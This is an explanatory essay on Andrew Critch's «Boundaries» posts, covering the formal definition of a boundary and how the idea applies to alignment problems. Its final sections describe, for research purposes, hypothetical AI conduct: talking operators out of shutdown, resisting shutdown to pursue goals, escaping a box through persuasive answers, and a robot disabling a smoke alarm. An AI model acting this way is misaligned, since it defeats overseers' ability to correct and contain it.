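# Critch's «Boundaries» Part 3b: aligning AI by respecting boundaries instead of maximizing values

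## What Critch proposed and what he proposed it against

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3b* is an essay on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in ways that are good for people. Critch, an AI safety researcher, posted it on 14 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI safety, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a more technical companion site. Much thinking about alignment asks how an AI could learn what people want and satisfy those wants. Critch proposes that researchers treat boundaries as more basic than anybody's preferences. He uses the word for what separates the inside of a living thing from the outside, as a skin does for a body and a border does for a country.

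Critch's central claim is that boundaries probably "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences or utility functions do, for the purpose of creating a good working relationship between humanity and AI. A concept that carves reality at the joints picks out a division that exists whether or not anyone cares about it. Critch avoids writing that humans prefer some boundary to be respected, because that would treat the boundary as just another preference. His main reason for favouring boundaries is that outsiders can detect a boundary by tracking how information flows across it, whereas they can only infer a preference from behaviour.

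The essay surveys eight known problems in alignment, such as how to confine an AI and how to keep it open to correction, and redescribes each in terms of boundaries. Critch does not state a finished alignment target, meaning an account of what an AI should aim at or comply with if alignment succeeds. He also does not mention coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for such a target, although later readers contrasted Critch's idea with it. He had at first asked readers to vote for one of the eight problems to treat in depth, but he covered all of them briefly and remarked that each probably deserved its own post.

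Part 3b came late in a series. In the index post, *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), Critch planned four steps: an idea missing from the foundations of game theory, problems in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has), gaps in approaches to AI alignment, and implications for existential risk. LessWrong's *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* (2023), a page that collects posts on the topic, dates the index and Part 1 to 26 July 2022, Part 2 to 6 August, and Part 3a to 30 October. The alignment step had by then grown into two posts, with the formal definition in Part 3a and the applications in Part 3b. Critch closed Part 3b by saying he had not decided what came next, and LessWrong's page lists no later numbered part.

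### Preferences, utility and three targets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes a preference as a comparative attitude, in which a person ranks one option above another. A utility function assigns larger numbers to outcomes the person likes more, spaced so that they also fit the person's choices between gambles. In an example from *Utility function*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, no ice cream counts as 0, vanilla as 5 and chocolate as 8. This person would choose guaranteed vanilla (5) over a coin toss between chocolate and nothing (half of 8, or 4), but would choose a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) over the vanilla. Adding 5 to every number, or multiplying them all by 12, changes none of these choices. The zero is therefore arbitrary, which matters for Critch's argument about bargaining.

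The most direct target for an AI would be to satisfy people's current preferences. One difficulty is that people make mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. An AI that grants the request gives Fred an empty box. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and distinguishes it from his volition, which is what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

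CEV extends this from one man to humankind. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like who they wished to be, and act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The extrapolation also covers how people would influence one another as they matured together. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself. He declined to build in a bill of rights because he thought programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. But he left room for a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

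An AI that maximizes welfare chooses whatever produces the most well-being, summed over everyone affected, regardless of what people want or would want. If the diamond would ruin Fred's life, such an AI keeps both boxes shut, however much he wants it and however well informed he is. Critch names only preferences and utility functions as the foundational concepts that boundaries should displace, so comparing his idea with welfare maximization or CEV is an interpretation of the essay.

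Paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, connects these targets to boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because they believe it will make the person better off. A maximizer of someone's good can meet these conditions just by comparing outcomes. If it predicts that Fred will end up better off when it overrules him, then overruling him scores higher, and nothing else in the calculation favours leaving the choice to him. The designers could include autonomy in their definition of a person's good, so that overruling Fred lowers the score, but other gains can still outweigh that loss. Even a maximizer of autonomy alone may restrict people's freedom now to give them more of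 it later, which is one argument for banning drugs that destroy the mind.

CEV raises a milder version of the worry. Giving Fred box B against his request would come close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak paternalism, which is interfering with the means a person has chosen because those means would defeat the person's own ends. Yudkowsky saw this danger and wrote that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". He thought an AI called for different precautions, and he expected it to extrapolate the human wish for freedom along with other wishes.

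Yudkowsky also listed several ways to help Fred: advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes and letting him look, handing him box B, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. Any of these can end with Fred holding the diamond, so they are hard to distinguish using a target based only on where the diamond ends up. They differ in who decides and in whether anyone has tampered with the situation without Fred's knowledge. A theory of boundaries is supposed to capture this kind of difference, although Yudkowsky did not use the example to make that point.

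### What Critch counts as a boundary

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, explained the term mostly by example. His examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a state's border. In each case, a physical or cognitive layer separates a living system from its environment, and the separation does not depend entirely on the system's own opinion.

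In four of the six examples, the boundary encloses more than one person. Critch speaks of living systems where other theorists speak of agents, because he wants to include things that don't act like a single decision-maker, such as a country whose government is divided. He also treats a workplace as a living system, made up of several people and their conventions. In one of his examples, a woman in a happy relationship follows a norm against discussing romance with colleagues, and so keeps the details of her private life out of the office. Critch sees this norm as protecting the office.

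Critch does not count every rule or norm as a boundary. In a culture where people do not touch each other without consent, a man who wants to hug his boss should ask first. The boss's personal space is the boundary, and asking is the accepted way to cross it. A rule about which fork to use at dinner is not a boundary, because it protects nothing comparable. Critch considered calling the series "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because of its association with social norms. That association has misled some readers, so Chris Lakin, who maintains LessWrong's page on the topic, often writes "membranes" instead.

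### The argument from bargaining

Critch uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain why a theory that already has utility functions also needs boundaries. Results called folk theorems show that when players meet repeatedly, or can talk and make commitments, a very large range of outcomes can be stable. Knowing everyone's utility function then does little to help us predict which outcome will occur or judge which one should. Bargaining theorists narrow the range by adding conditions that a reasonable agreement ought to meet.

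Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out the classic solution for two parties. He began from the arbitrariness seen in the ice cream example: if *u* describes a person's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. To get a fixed reference he assigned zero to the outcome in which the two do not cooperate. Theorists now call this the disagreement point, meaning what each party is left with if the negotiation fails. Nash then required that the parties leave no improvement for both of them unused, that they come out equal when their positions are symmetrical, and that removing options they would not have chosen makes no difference. Only one rule meets these conditions. The parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains,

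(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

This requires *d*₁ and *d*₂ to stay fixed during the negotiation. Nash assumed that nothing one party does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. Critch points out that in real negotiations, how people behave during the negotiation often changes what they get outside it. For example, someone who receives an unacceptable threat during a business deal may have the other person arrested. Nash knew of this limitation, and his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

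An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this. Ana and Ben may divide $100 if they agree on the shares, and each values every extra dollar equally. If the talks fail, Ana falls back on $20 and Ben on $40. If Ana's share is *x*, Nash's solution maximizes (*x* − 20)(60 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 40, so Ana gets $40 and Ben gets $60. Each gains $20 over the fallback, in line with Nash's result that two such bargainers make the same money profit.

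Now suppose that Ana can destroy Ben's fallback without losing anything herself, and Ben believes she will if the talks fail. His fallback drops to zero, so the product becomes (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 60. Ana now gets $60 and Ben gets $40, the reverse of their earlier shares. The total is the same and both still value money as before. Ana gets an extra $20 because nothing protects Ben's fallback, and she never has to carry out the threat.

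A constant fallback needs a protected place to fall back to, and Critch writes that for many people this place is home. Norms such as minding one's own business, or letting people do as they like in their own houses, make bargaining simpler because they give everyone a well-defined alternative to agreeing. He suggests finding the disagreement point by asking what protections exist before the negotiation starts. The first question is whether each party has a strong physical boundary around it. If not, the next is whether a social convention protects the boundary. If that fails too, the last is whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, that is, without knowing which position they would occupy. Critch labels these proposals research ideas, but presents his account of disagreement points as settled theory.

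The argument makes a good case that utility functions alone leave something out. It does not show that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, which Critch later proposed in Part 3b. Ben's $40 still matters because Ben values it, and the boundary only determines whether he can count on it. Critch's stronger claim relies on the idea that observers can identify boundaries more objectively than preferences.

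Critch extends the argument from households to states and then to AI. He observes that wars are almost entirely about actual or threatened boundary violations and where the new boundaries will run. He likewise sees human extinction through AI as a question of whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind and those around territory and cyberspace. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, points out that an AI could in theory steer the world to the best outcome for humanity while ignoring every human boundary, so that an outcome with high utility could be the least acceptable one in terms of boundaries. He thinks it almost certainly impossible in practice for an AI to reach the best outcome this way.

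### How new the idea was

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, liked Part 1 but objected to its account of what others had missed. Critch had written that most attempts to formally describe living rational agents, especially those based on utility, lack the idea that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Kulveit replied that this overlooked a good deal of academic work. He cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, who developed active inference, a theory of how organisms perceive and act. Kulveit estimated that they had explained the importance of boundaries in dozens to hundreds of papers. He also cited the field of autopoiesis, which studies how living systems produce and maintain themselves. He granted that the idea of boundaries is less common in most of economics and game theory.

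Critch accepted the references but answered that such work had not adequately reached the fields that rely on utility, and that he had claimed a gap in utility theory, not in "the mind of all of humanity". The title of Part 1 supports him, since it refers to a concept missing from utility theory. But the sentence Kulveit quoted is broader than the title, and the correction to that sentence is fair.

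Three months later, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) compared his approach with Friston's. He found the underlying picture very similar, and noted that a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston divides an organism from its surroundings in nearly the same way as he does. He disagrees with their assumption that, behind its boundary, an organism minimizes a quantity they call free energy. Critch thinks that many organisms settle for good enough, and that they persist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers. He also found Friston's writing hard to follow on what counts as a decision or an action, so he built his own mathematics from scratch.

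## How a boundary is defined and a violation measured

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary by describing the living system it belongs to. A living system is a part of the world with an interior, which Critch calls its viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera causally from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others inward. The boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain all of these properties.

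### The world in four parts

Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain. At each time step, the world is in some complete state *W*, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Someone who knew the present state in full could therefore learn nothing more about the future by studying the past. Critch leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics because he does not think the omission makes the concept useless.

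Critch then splits the state into four parts. For a person, the viscera *V* might include her organs and thoughts. The active boundary *A*, which he interprets as actions, consists of features that the viscera mainly control, such as the movements of her hands. The passive boundary *P*, which he interprets as perceptions, consists of features that the surroundings mainly control, such as the light falling on her retinas. The environment *E* is everything else. Every feature of the world belongs to exactly one part, but the parts don't have to be separate regions of space.

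From one time step to the next, each of the four parts could directly influence itself and the other three, which makes sixteen possible influences. Critch's definition allows twelve of them and requires the other four to be nearly absent.

| Part at the next time step | May depend directly on | Should hardly depend directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera *V* | *V*, *A*, *P* | *E* |
| Active boundary *A* | *V*, *A*, *P* | *E* |
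| Passive boundary *P* | *A*, *P*, *E* | *V* |
| Environment *E* | *A*, *P*, *E* | *V* |

The outside can still affect the inside, but only through perception. A torch changes the state of the eye, and the eye then changes the state of the brain. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system independent. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because it has an outward and an inward channel.

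Scott Garrabrant, whose earlier theory of Cartesian frames resembles this one, liked the direction of the arrows but doubted that every boundary feature belongs to either *A* or *P*. He expected both sides to control some features, and neither side to control others. The pressure on a palm during a handshake might be a feature that both sides control. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit among contributors, to assign each feature. Garrabrant called this interesting but too approximate for his taste.

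### Counting the bits that leak

To measure the leaks, Critch uses conditional mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*). It is the average number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X* to someone who already knows *Z*, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With a prime marking the next time step, the two measures are

infiltration = Agg *I*((*V*′, *A*′); *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

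exfiltration = Agg *I*((*P*′, *E*′); *V* | *A*, *P*, *E*).

Agg stands for a way to combine the values from all time steps into one number, such as taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much the surroundings reveal about the system's next interior state and actions beyond what its present interior and boundary reveal. Exfiltration is how much the interior reveals about the next perceptions and surroundings beyond what the present boundary and surroundings reveal. An example of exfiltration would be reading someone's mind without relying on anything she says or does. The boundary is perfect if infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

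A made-up case shows how the numbers behave. Let *E* be a single fair coin, unrelated to the system's present *V*, *A* and *P*. A hidden channel copies the coin into the next state of the viscera with probability *q*. Otherwise the viscera take the result of a fresh coin flip, and they keep no record of which of the two happened. They then match the outside coin with probability (1 + *q*)/2, and the infiltration at that step is

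1 − *H*((1 + *q*)/2),

where *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability *p*. At *q* = 0 the viscera match the coin only by chance, and infiltration is 0 bits. At *q* = 1 they always match, and it is 1 bit. At *q* = 0.5 they match three times in four, which gives about 0.19 bits. That is much less than half a bit, because someone who looks at the viscera cannot distinguish the copies from the fresh flips.

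The choice of Agg can greatly change the measured infiltration. If the channel is fully open in one step out of a thousand and shut in all the others, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. An AI that had to keep the average low could therefore still intrude drastically, as long as it did so rarely.

The formula can also give zero when a leak exists. Suppose *P* already shows how the coin landed, and the hidden channel also copies the result into the viscera. Once *P* is known, *E* adds no information about the viscera, so infiltration is zero however wide the channel is. Critch does not discuss this case, but it follows from conditioning on *P*. To find such a channel, an investigator would have to intervene, for example by changing the coin while holding the perception fixed.

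### The decision rule

The last part of the definition is a decision rule, which Critch defines as any function that takes the present *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. The rule leaves out *E*, so it treats the system as if the surroundings could affect it only through perception. A rule has a low description error if it predicts well what the system will do, whether or not the system decides wisely.

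One of Critch's suggested measures of error is the average surprise, beyond unavoidable randomness, of someone who predicts the system's behaviour from the rule. With this measure, a standard identity in information theory splits the error at each step into two parts:

error = *I*((*V*′, *A*′); *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*) + error from misjudging how the system responds to *V*, *A* and *P*.

The first part is the infiltration at that step, so even the best rule has at least that much error. In the coin example with *q* = 0.5, the best rule predicts an even chance of heads and still has an error of 0.19 bits. Critch states only the limiting case, that no rule can describe a system perfectly unless infiltration is zero.

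A rule is a good fit over a stretch of time if its total error stays small. This requires the boundary to stay fairly intact and the system's own choices not to make the rule inaccurate later. For example, a rule that leads an animal off a cliff stops describing the animal once the fall kills it. Critch thus expresses survival as a loop in which the system follows a rule and the results keep that rule true. He gives a matching condition for the surroundings, which must stay hospitable enough for the system to have a niche.

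This definition is so broad that a rock arguably qualifies, because any function of the right form counts as a decision rule, including the rule of staying as it is. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, discuss a similar problem in defining agents. Anything counts as maximizing a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so this description is never wrong but predicts nothing. They exclude such cases by requiring an agent's behaviour to vary with its circumstances, but Critch has no comparable condition.

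### Crossing a boundary without violating it

Living systems sometimes open their boundaries on purpose, and a crossing is a violation only if it fails to respect the system's own decision rule. Critch gives the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its membrane to exchange DNA. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

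The distinction is easy to lose. Lakin, explaining Part 3a to other readers, defined a boundary violation simply as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. An AI that enforced this definition could interfere with medical treatment. The AI safety researcher davidad hoped to build boundaries into a larger safety plan. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), he gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Because the blade breaks through the skin and reaches the viscera, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it.

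For this reason davidad wanted what he calls boundary protocols, accepted procedures for opening and crossing a boundary. He attributes the idea to Critch and thinks it would be strictly better than his own simpler use of boundaries if it worked, but he wrote that he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details. The surgical patient shows part of the difficulty, because she consents while awake but the surgeon operates while she is unconscious. Critch's rule applies from one time step to the next, so a protocol would have to add some record of what she agreed to, with whom and for how long.

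### Manipulation through the senses

Suppose a swindler emails a woman that her bank account is frozen, and she sends him money. The message changes the light on her retinas, which belongs to *P*, and then her brain. Once *V*, *A* and *P* are known, knowing the swindler's hidden plans doesn't improve a prediction of what she will do next, so the message adds no infiltration. In the coin example, infiltration is also 0 bits if the system sees the coin and copies what it sees, even though the outside then completely determines the next inner state.

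Critch's account of violations depends on the decision rule as well as on bits, but the deception doesn't count as a violation under his definition of the rule either. The woman's rule covers her responses to everything she might see, including a convincing forgery, so she is following it when she pays. Likewise, if a parasite got Bailey to open its membrane by imitating another paramecium, Bailey would still have been following its rule. The condition does rule out lies that destroy the system as a decision-maker, such as one that persuades a person to drink poison. Brainwashing could still pass, since the viscera include all of a person's beliefs and values, and a detailed enough rule would describe how these change under pressure. A commenter on Lakin's explanation made the related complaint that knowing an attacker can come in only through the expected entrance helps little, and Lakin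 agreed.

A stricter account of consent might fill the gap. Critch cites the Belmont Report, the American ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful institution should respect people's autonomy. Under those principles, consent should be informed and voluntary. But to judge whether the woman's consent was informed, an AI would need to know what she believes, whether it is true and which facts matter to her. It might also consider what she would have done had she known the truth, the question Yudkowsky asked about Fred and the diamond. An AI that protects people from deception therefore has to model their beliefs and preferences as well as count bits.

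### How objective the bits are

Critch relies on this kind of measurement when he argues in Part 3b that boundaries are more objective than preferences. He writes that different observers can often detect a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables". In Part 3a, he also speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. He expects very different parties to agree more easily on norms they can state in widely shared concepts, such as information and causation. He thinks there may be a theorem here but does not offer one.

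One commenter on Part 3b replied that preferences also exist in the physical world and can be fully visible, as when someone reads a program's source code. The commenter conceded that human preferences are usually hidden, probably behind a boundary that is easier to detect than the preferences themselves. On this view, boundaries have a practical advantage over preferences in the human case, but the two do not differ in kind.

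Counting bits also requires specifying the variables they flow between. Critch's four variables together describe every detail of the world, which nobody can measure, so observers have to use a simplified model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real edge in the world. They argue that the mathematics supports only the first, and that the second requires additional metaphysical assumptions. They were criticizing Friston and his colleagues, but Critch also wants a real edge, and any bits he could count would come from a model.

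*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A programmer could likewise draw an artificial agent's boundary around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers. The paper's argument is philosophical and leaves a formal proof for later work. Critch could answer that observers should choose the boundary that leaks least, but this test would sometimes give the wrong boundary, because a person together with the locked room around her may leak less than the person alone.

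Lakin raises a further problem in his dialogue with davidad. If someone could simulate another person's brain from a detailed scan, that person would no longer be sovereign from the simulator's point of view, and the idea of a boundary would break down. Once the surroundings contain a simulation that tracks the person exactly, her viscera can pass no new information to them. Exfiltration in Critch's formula then drops to zero, the same value as for a perfect boundary, even though she has lost all her privacy.

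Davidad agreed with Lakin that Markov blankets might help an AI locate the boundaries that matter. In a comment on the dialogue, Miyazono suggested that people sometimes have to choose among several possible boundaries, and listed questions where preferences may matter: when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin a person may give someone else. Everyone exhales carbon dioxide around other people, and a little alcohol differs from a lot. Counting bits of information does not settle the question about toxins, because a harmless dose and a lethal one could carry the same number. Miyazono thought allowing some choice would help because designers could then adopt the boundaries that local law already protects. He guessed that boundaries found without such choices might still be enough for preserving life.

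### Following an agent that moves

Another objection is that no Markov blanket can follow an agent whose path depends on events. Abram Demski (2023) presented this argument, which is Sam Eisenstat's, in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, and illustrated it with a grasshopper that may jump left or right, depending on what it senses. The example models the world as a network in which each node describes a small region of space at one moment, and a blanket is a fixed set of these nodes. If the blanket covers both landing places, it includes some empty air, but if it leaves them out, it misses some of the grasshopper. Finding out which way the grasshopper jumped doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone fills in what happened. The modeller could instead create a node that represents the grasshopper wherever it goes, but would have to identify the grasshopper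 first.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket does not have to be a set of nodes in the network. It can be any variable that makes the inside and outside independent once it is known, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this, withdrew his endorsement of the post, and added a note that the argument had wrongly assumed that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model. Critch's definition already has some of the flexibility Wentworth described, because the boundary is a function of the state of the whole world and can be in different places in different states.

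Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea still does not specify where the agent is. Demski pointed out that the state of the grasshopper's skin, wherever it is, depends in a complicated way on the state of the whole world, and that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on such a variable. Critch needs his variables to have causes and effects, because otherwise he cannot separate actions from perceptions. His two formulas do not supply the causal direction by themselves, since swapping *V* with *E* and *A* with *P* turns the formula for infiltration into the formula for exfiltration. Critch also uses a single clock for his whole world, which davidad, in a discussion with Lakin, calls clearly inadequate. Davidad would use only the order in which causes precede effects, and he reports that Garrabrant wants a definition that does not depend on time at all.

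One commenter proposed recovering the causal direction with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model must have the same result as making the corresponding change in the detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues use this theory to determine when several agents count as one. In one of their examples, a learning system consists of a critic, which learns to predict rewards, and an actor, which chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part maximizes the reward itself, but a simple model that treats the pair as a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid summary. This supports Critch's practice of treating a workplace or a country as one living system, but someone still has to propose a grouping before it can be tested.

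### Finding boundaries in data

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, came closer to detecting boundaries without such a proposal. Their algorithm observes many small elements over time and labels each one, at each moment, as inside an object, part of its boundary or part of the environment. An element cannot pass directly from inside to outside. In a simulated burning fuse, the labels tracked the flame as it moved along the fuse and went out. This is good evidence, at least for a simple system, that a blanket can move with the thing it surrounds.

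The same experiments suggest that data alone do not determine one correct boundary. Beck and Ramstead also simulated a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and sends the last one swinging. Their algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment. Next most often, it labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. A system can contain exponentially many blankets, and the researchers could not choose among them using information theory alone, so they added a preference for the simplest overall description. They write that a label is justified by its usefulness for prediction and has no special metaphysical status. Their algorithm also does not divide the boundary into active and passive parts, as Critch's definition requires.

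Work from 2026 shows how much the choice of boundary can depend on purposes. In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) adapted the algorithm for product design, where the boundary might be the surface of a cup. When the data are weak, the designer's requirements largely determine which boundary the adapted version finds. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) measures influence in both directions by intervening, as Critch's arrows require, but the experimenter specifies the boundary in advance. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) instead derives the boundary and lets outside influence enter only through boundary variables, much as Critch does. It also requires the boundary to preserve the distinctions the system needs for its goal-directed work. On that account, fully determining where a system's boundary lies requires knowing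 something about its goals.

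## How the post redescribes eight alignment problems

In Part 3b, Critch applies his definition of a boundary to eight known problems, sorted into six groups. Readers had voted beforehand on how much each problem interested them. Preference plasticity, the fact that human preferences change, including under the influence of others, scored 12 out of 12. Corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let its makers correct, change or shut it down, scored only 3. Critch treats these two together because corrigibility is about humans changing AI systems, and he sees preference plasticity as roughly the reverse, since it is partly about AI systems changing humans.

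### Preference plasticity and corrigibility

Changeable preferences are a problem for any AI that aims to satisfy them. If Fred wants a diamond and the AI cannot find one, it could persuade him to want an empty box instead. His preferences would then be satisfied, so counting satisfied preferences would reveal no problem. Critch locates the problem in the persuasion. He calls letting someone else change your preferences "a profound kind of vulnerability" and a way of opening a boundary, so he wants to know when opening it is good.

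Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far evidence should move a belief. If Fred thinks boxes A and B are equally likely to hold the diamond, and a friend who is right four times in five tells him it is in B, he should now be 80% confident that it is in B. There is no accepted rule for how much more he should want a pearl because four of his friends want pearls. Critch points out that if people had such a rule, they could ask AI systems to respect it when influencing human preferences. But he doesn't see where it would come from, other than from our preferences about which rule to use.

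Critch looks for a clue in how changing preferences affect groups. People who want the same things get along more easily, and Critch thinks both beliefs and preferences spread between people in a "somewhat uncontrolled fashion". He suspects that this helps hold society together, though he knows of no satisfying study of the saying that people become the average of those closest to them. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments that a bigger factor is which topics the people nearby think about, and Critch agreed that this might be the main route. Neither applied the point to AI, but a system that selects what people read about could shift their views without telling them anything false.

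Critch bases his hope for a better rule on an analogy with biology. Michael Levin, a professor at Tufts University, studies gap junctions, which are channels between neighbouring cells. According to Critch, Levin's work shows how opening these channels lets cells cooperate and make decisions as a group, and how it affects the formation and destruction of cancer. Embryo cells build a body despite, as Critch puts it, "just being sloshy bags of water and protein gradients". He thinks an abstract account of when these cells open, close and construct boundaries could show when people should let preferences flow in and out of themselves.

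The analogy makes it plausible that complicated cooperation can work without anything like Bayes' rule, but it is less promising as a source of norms. Biologists can judge the behaviour of an embryo's cells by whether a healthy body results, and healthy development kills many cells, including those between the fingers. If we judged people's openness to influence by whether a well-functioning society resulted, individuals would lose the protection that boundaries are supposed to give them.

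In Critch's account, a corrigible AI must let humans reach into its processing, for example to shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also not interfere too much with people's thinking about whether to correct it, a condition Critch included at Scott Garrabrant's suggestion. An incorrigible AI keeps a boundary around its processing that humans cannot effectively get through, so a solution would prescribe how and when the AI should open that boundary.

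The condition about human thinking adds to the everyday idea of an off switch by ruling out an AI that obeys every shutdown command but talks its operators out of giving any. It's hard to say what counts as "too much", because an honest warning that a shutdown will destroy a week's work also affects the operators' decision. Measuring infiltration doesn't distinguish honest messages from manipulative ones, since both arrive through the senses.

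A programmer who rewrites an AI's goals and an AI that rewrites a person's goals both cross another system's boundary. Critch wants to allow the first and restrict the second, but his definition of a boundary applies equally to both systems, so the distinction needs another basis, such as the authority people have over machines they build. That authority must also exclude strangers, or a corrigible AI would let any thief change its goals. An AI pursuing almost any goal can still expect to achieve less of it once someone has switched it off, and describing corrigibility in terms of boundaries does not remove this main obstacle. Critch clarifies what a solution to these two problems must contain but does not give a method for building one.

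### Broken abstractions and leaky boxes

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for ways to achieve a goal, possibly not the one its designers intended. Critch pictures three nested loops. The innermost loop runs the model, the middle loop trains it, and in the outer loop humans try out different specifications of what they want. The running model can violate the intentions behind its training, which is called the inner alignment problem. The training can also violate the humans' intentions, which is called the outer alignment problem. Critch describes both as an inner loop breaking the abstraction of the loop around it.

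An abstraction here is a simplified picture of the world that still allows useful predictions. Let *w* be the full state of the world, *T* the rule by which the world really changes, Abstr the operation that strips out details, and *T*′ the rule a person uses to predict changes in the simplified picture. The abstraction is accurate if

*T*′(Abstr(*w*)) ≈ Abstr(*T*(*w*)).

In words, simplifying first and then predicting should give about the same result as letting the world run and then simplifying. An office manager might rely on the rule that a silent smoke alarm tonight means an undamaged building tomorrow. If a cleaning robot has learned to avoid noise and disconnects the alarm, her rule stops working, and her predictions now depend on the state of the wiring, which she could safely ignore before. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation because it takes away people's ability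 to choose actions for the effects they want.

Researchers could test the equation, at least in a small simulated world. It is too broad as a definition of wrongdoing, because a useful invention can also make old predictions fail. It is also too narrow, because an AI could keep a person's predictions accurate by keeping her life monotonous. Critch concludes that every loop needs some respect for boundaries, including other systems' abstractions. He does not explain how to train a model to have that respect, and training could fail to instill it in the same way that it can fail to instill an intended goal.

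Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through restricted output channels. Critch advises defining the box by information flow rather than preferences, in line with his claim that boundaries are easier to observe. Some people had suggested that a properly aligned AI would not need a box, since it would know to stay inside just because people preferred it. Critch's advice is the nearest he comes to a usable method, because engineers can cut cables and monitor network traffic without knowing what the AI or anybody else wants. But a useful box has to let answers out, and an answer can persuade the person who reads it. Allowing only short answers reduces this danger but also makes the AI less useful.

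### Scoped consequentialism

A consequentialist chooses actions for their results and doesn't care whether the process leading to those results is good. Critch lists this as an alignment problem because, as Yudkowsky had argued, such reasoning conflicts with corrigibility and containment for many goals. An AI can usually achieve more if it stays switched on and escapes containment. Critch proposes scoped consequentialism instead, in which an agent pursues a goal but keeps both its thinking and its actions within an agreed scope.

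The idea comes from ordinary employment, where a scope of work tells a worker what to achieve and which features of the world to consider and use in achieving it. Critch's example is an electrician who repairs things in a customer's home when asked but may not sneak in to unplug the living-room heater, even if this would prevent electrical problems. By default, the customer is the boundary between her home and the electrician. When she opens that boundary for a repair, the electrician is supposed to affect the rest of her life only through the repair.

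These limits are approximate. If the electrician overhears the customer talking about *Game of Thrones* on the phone and makes a joke, nobody needs to report a violation, and Critch thinks a small crossing that turns out fine can even be comforting. But it would be wrong for the electrician to hack a broken thermostat to email the customer's mother from the customer's account, even if the email only asked her to bring wire cutters for the job.

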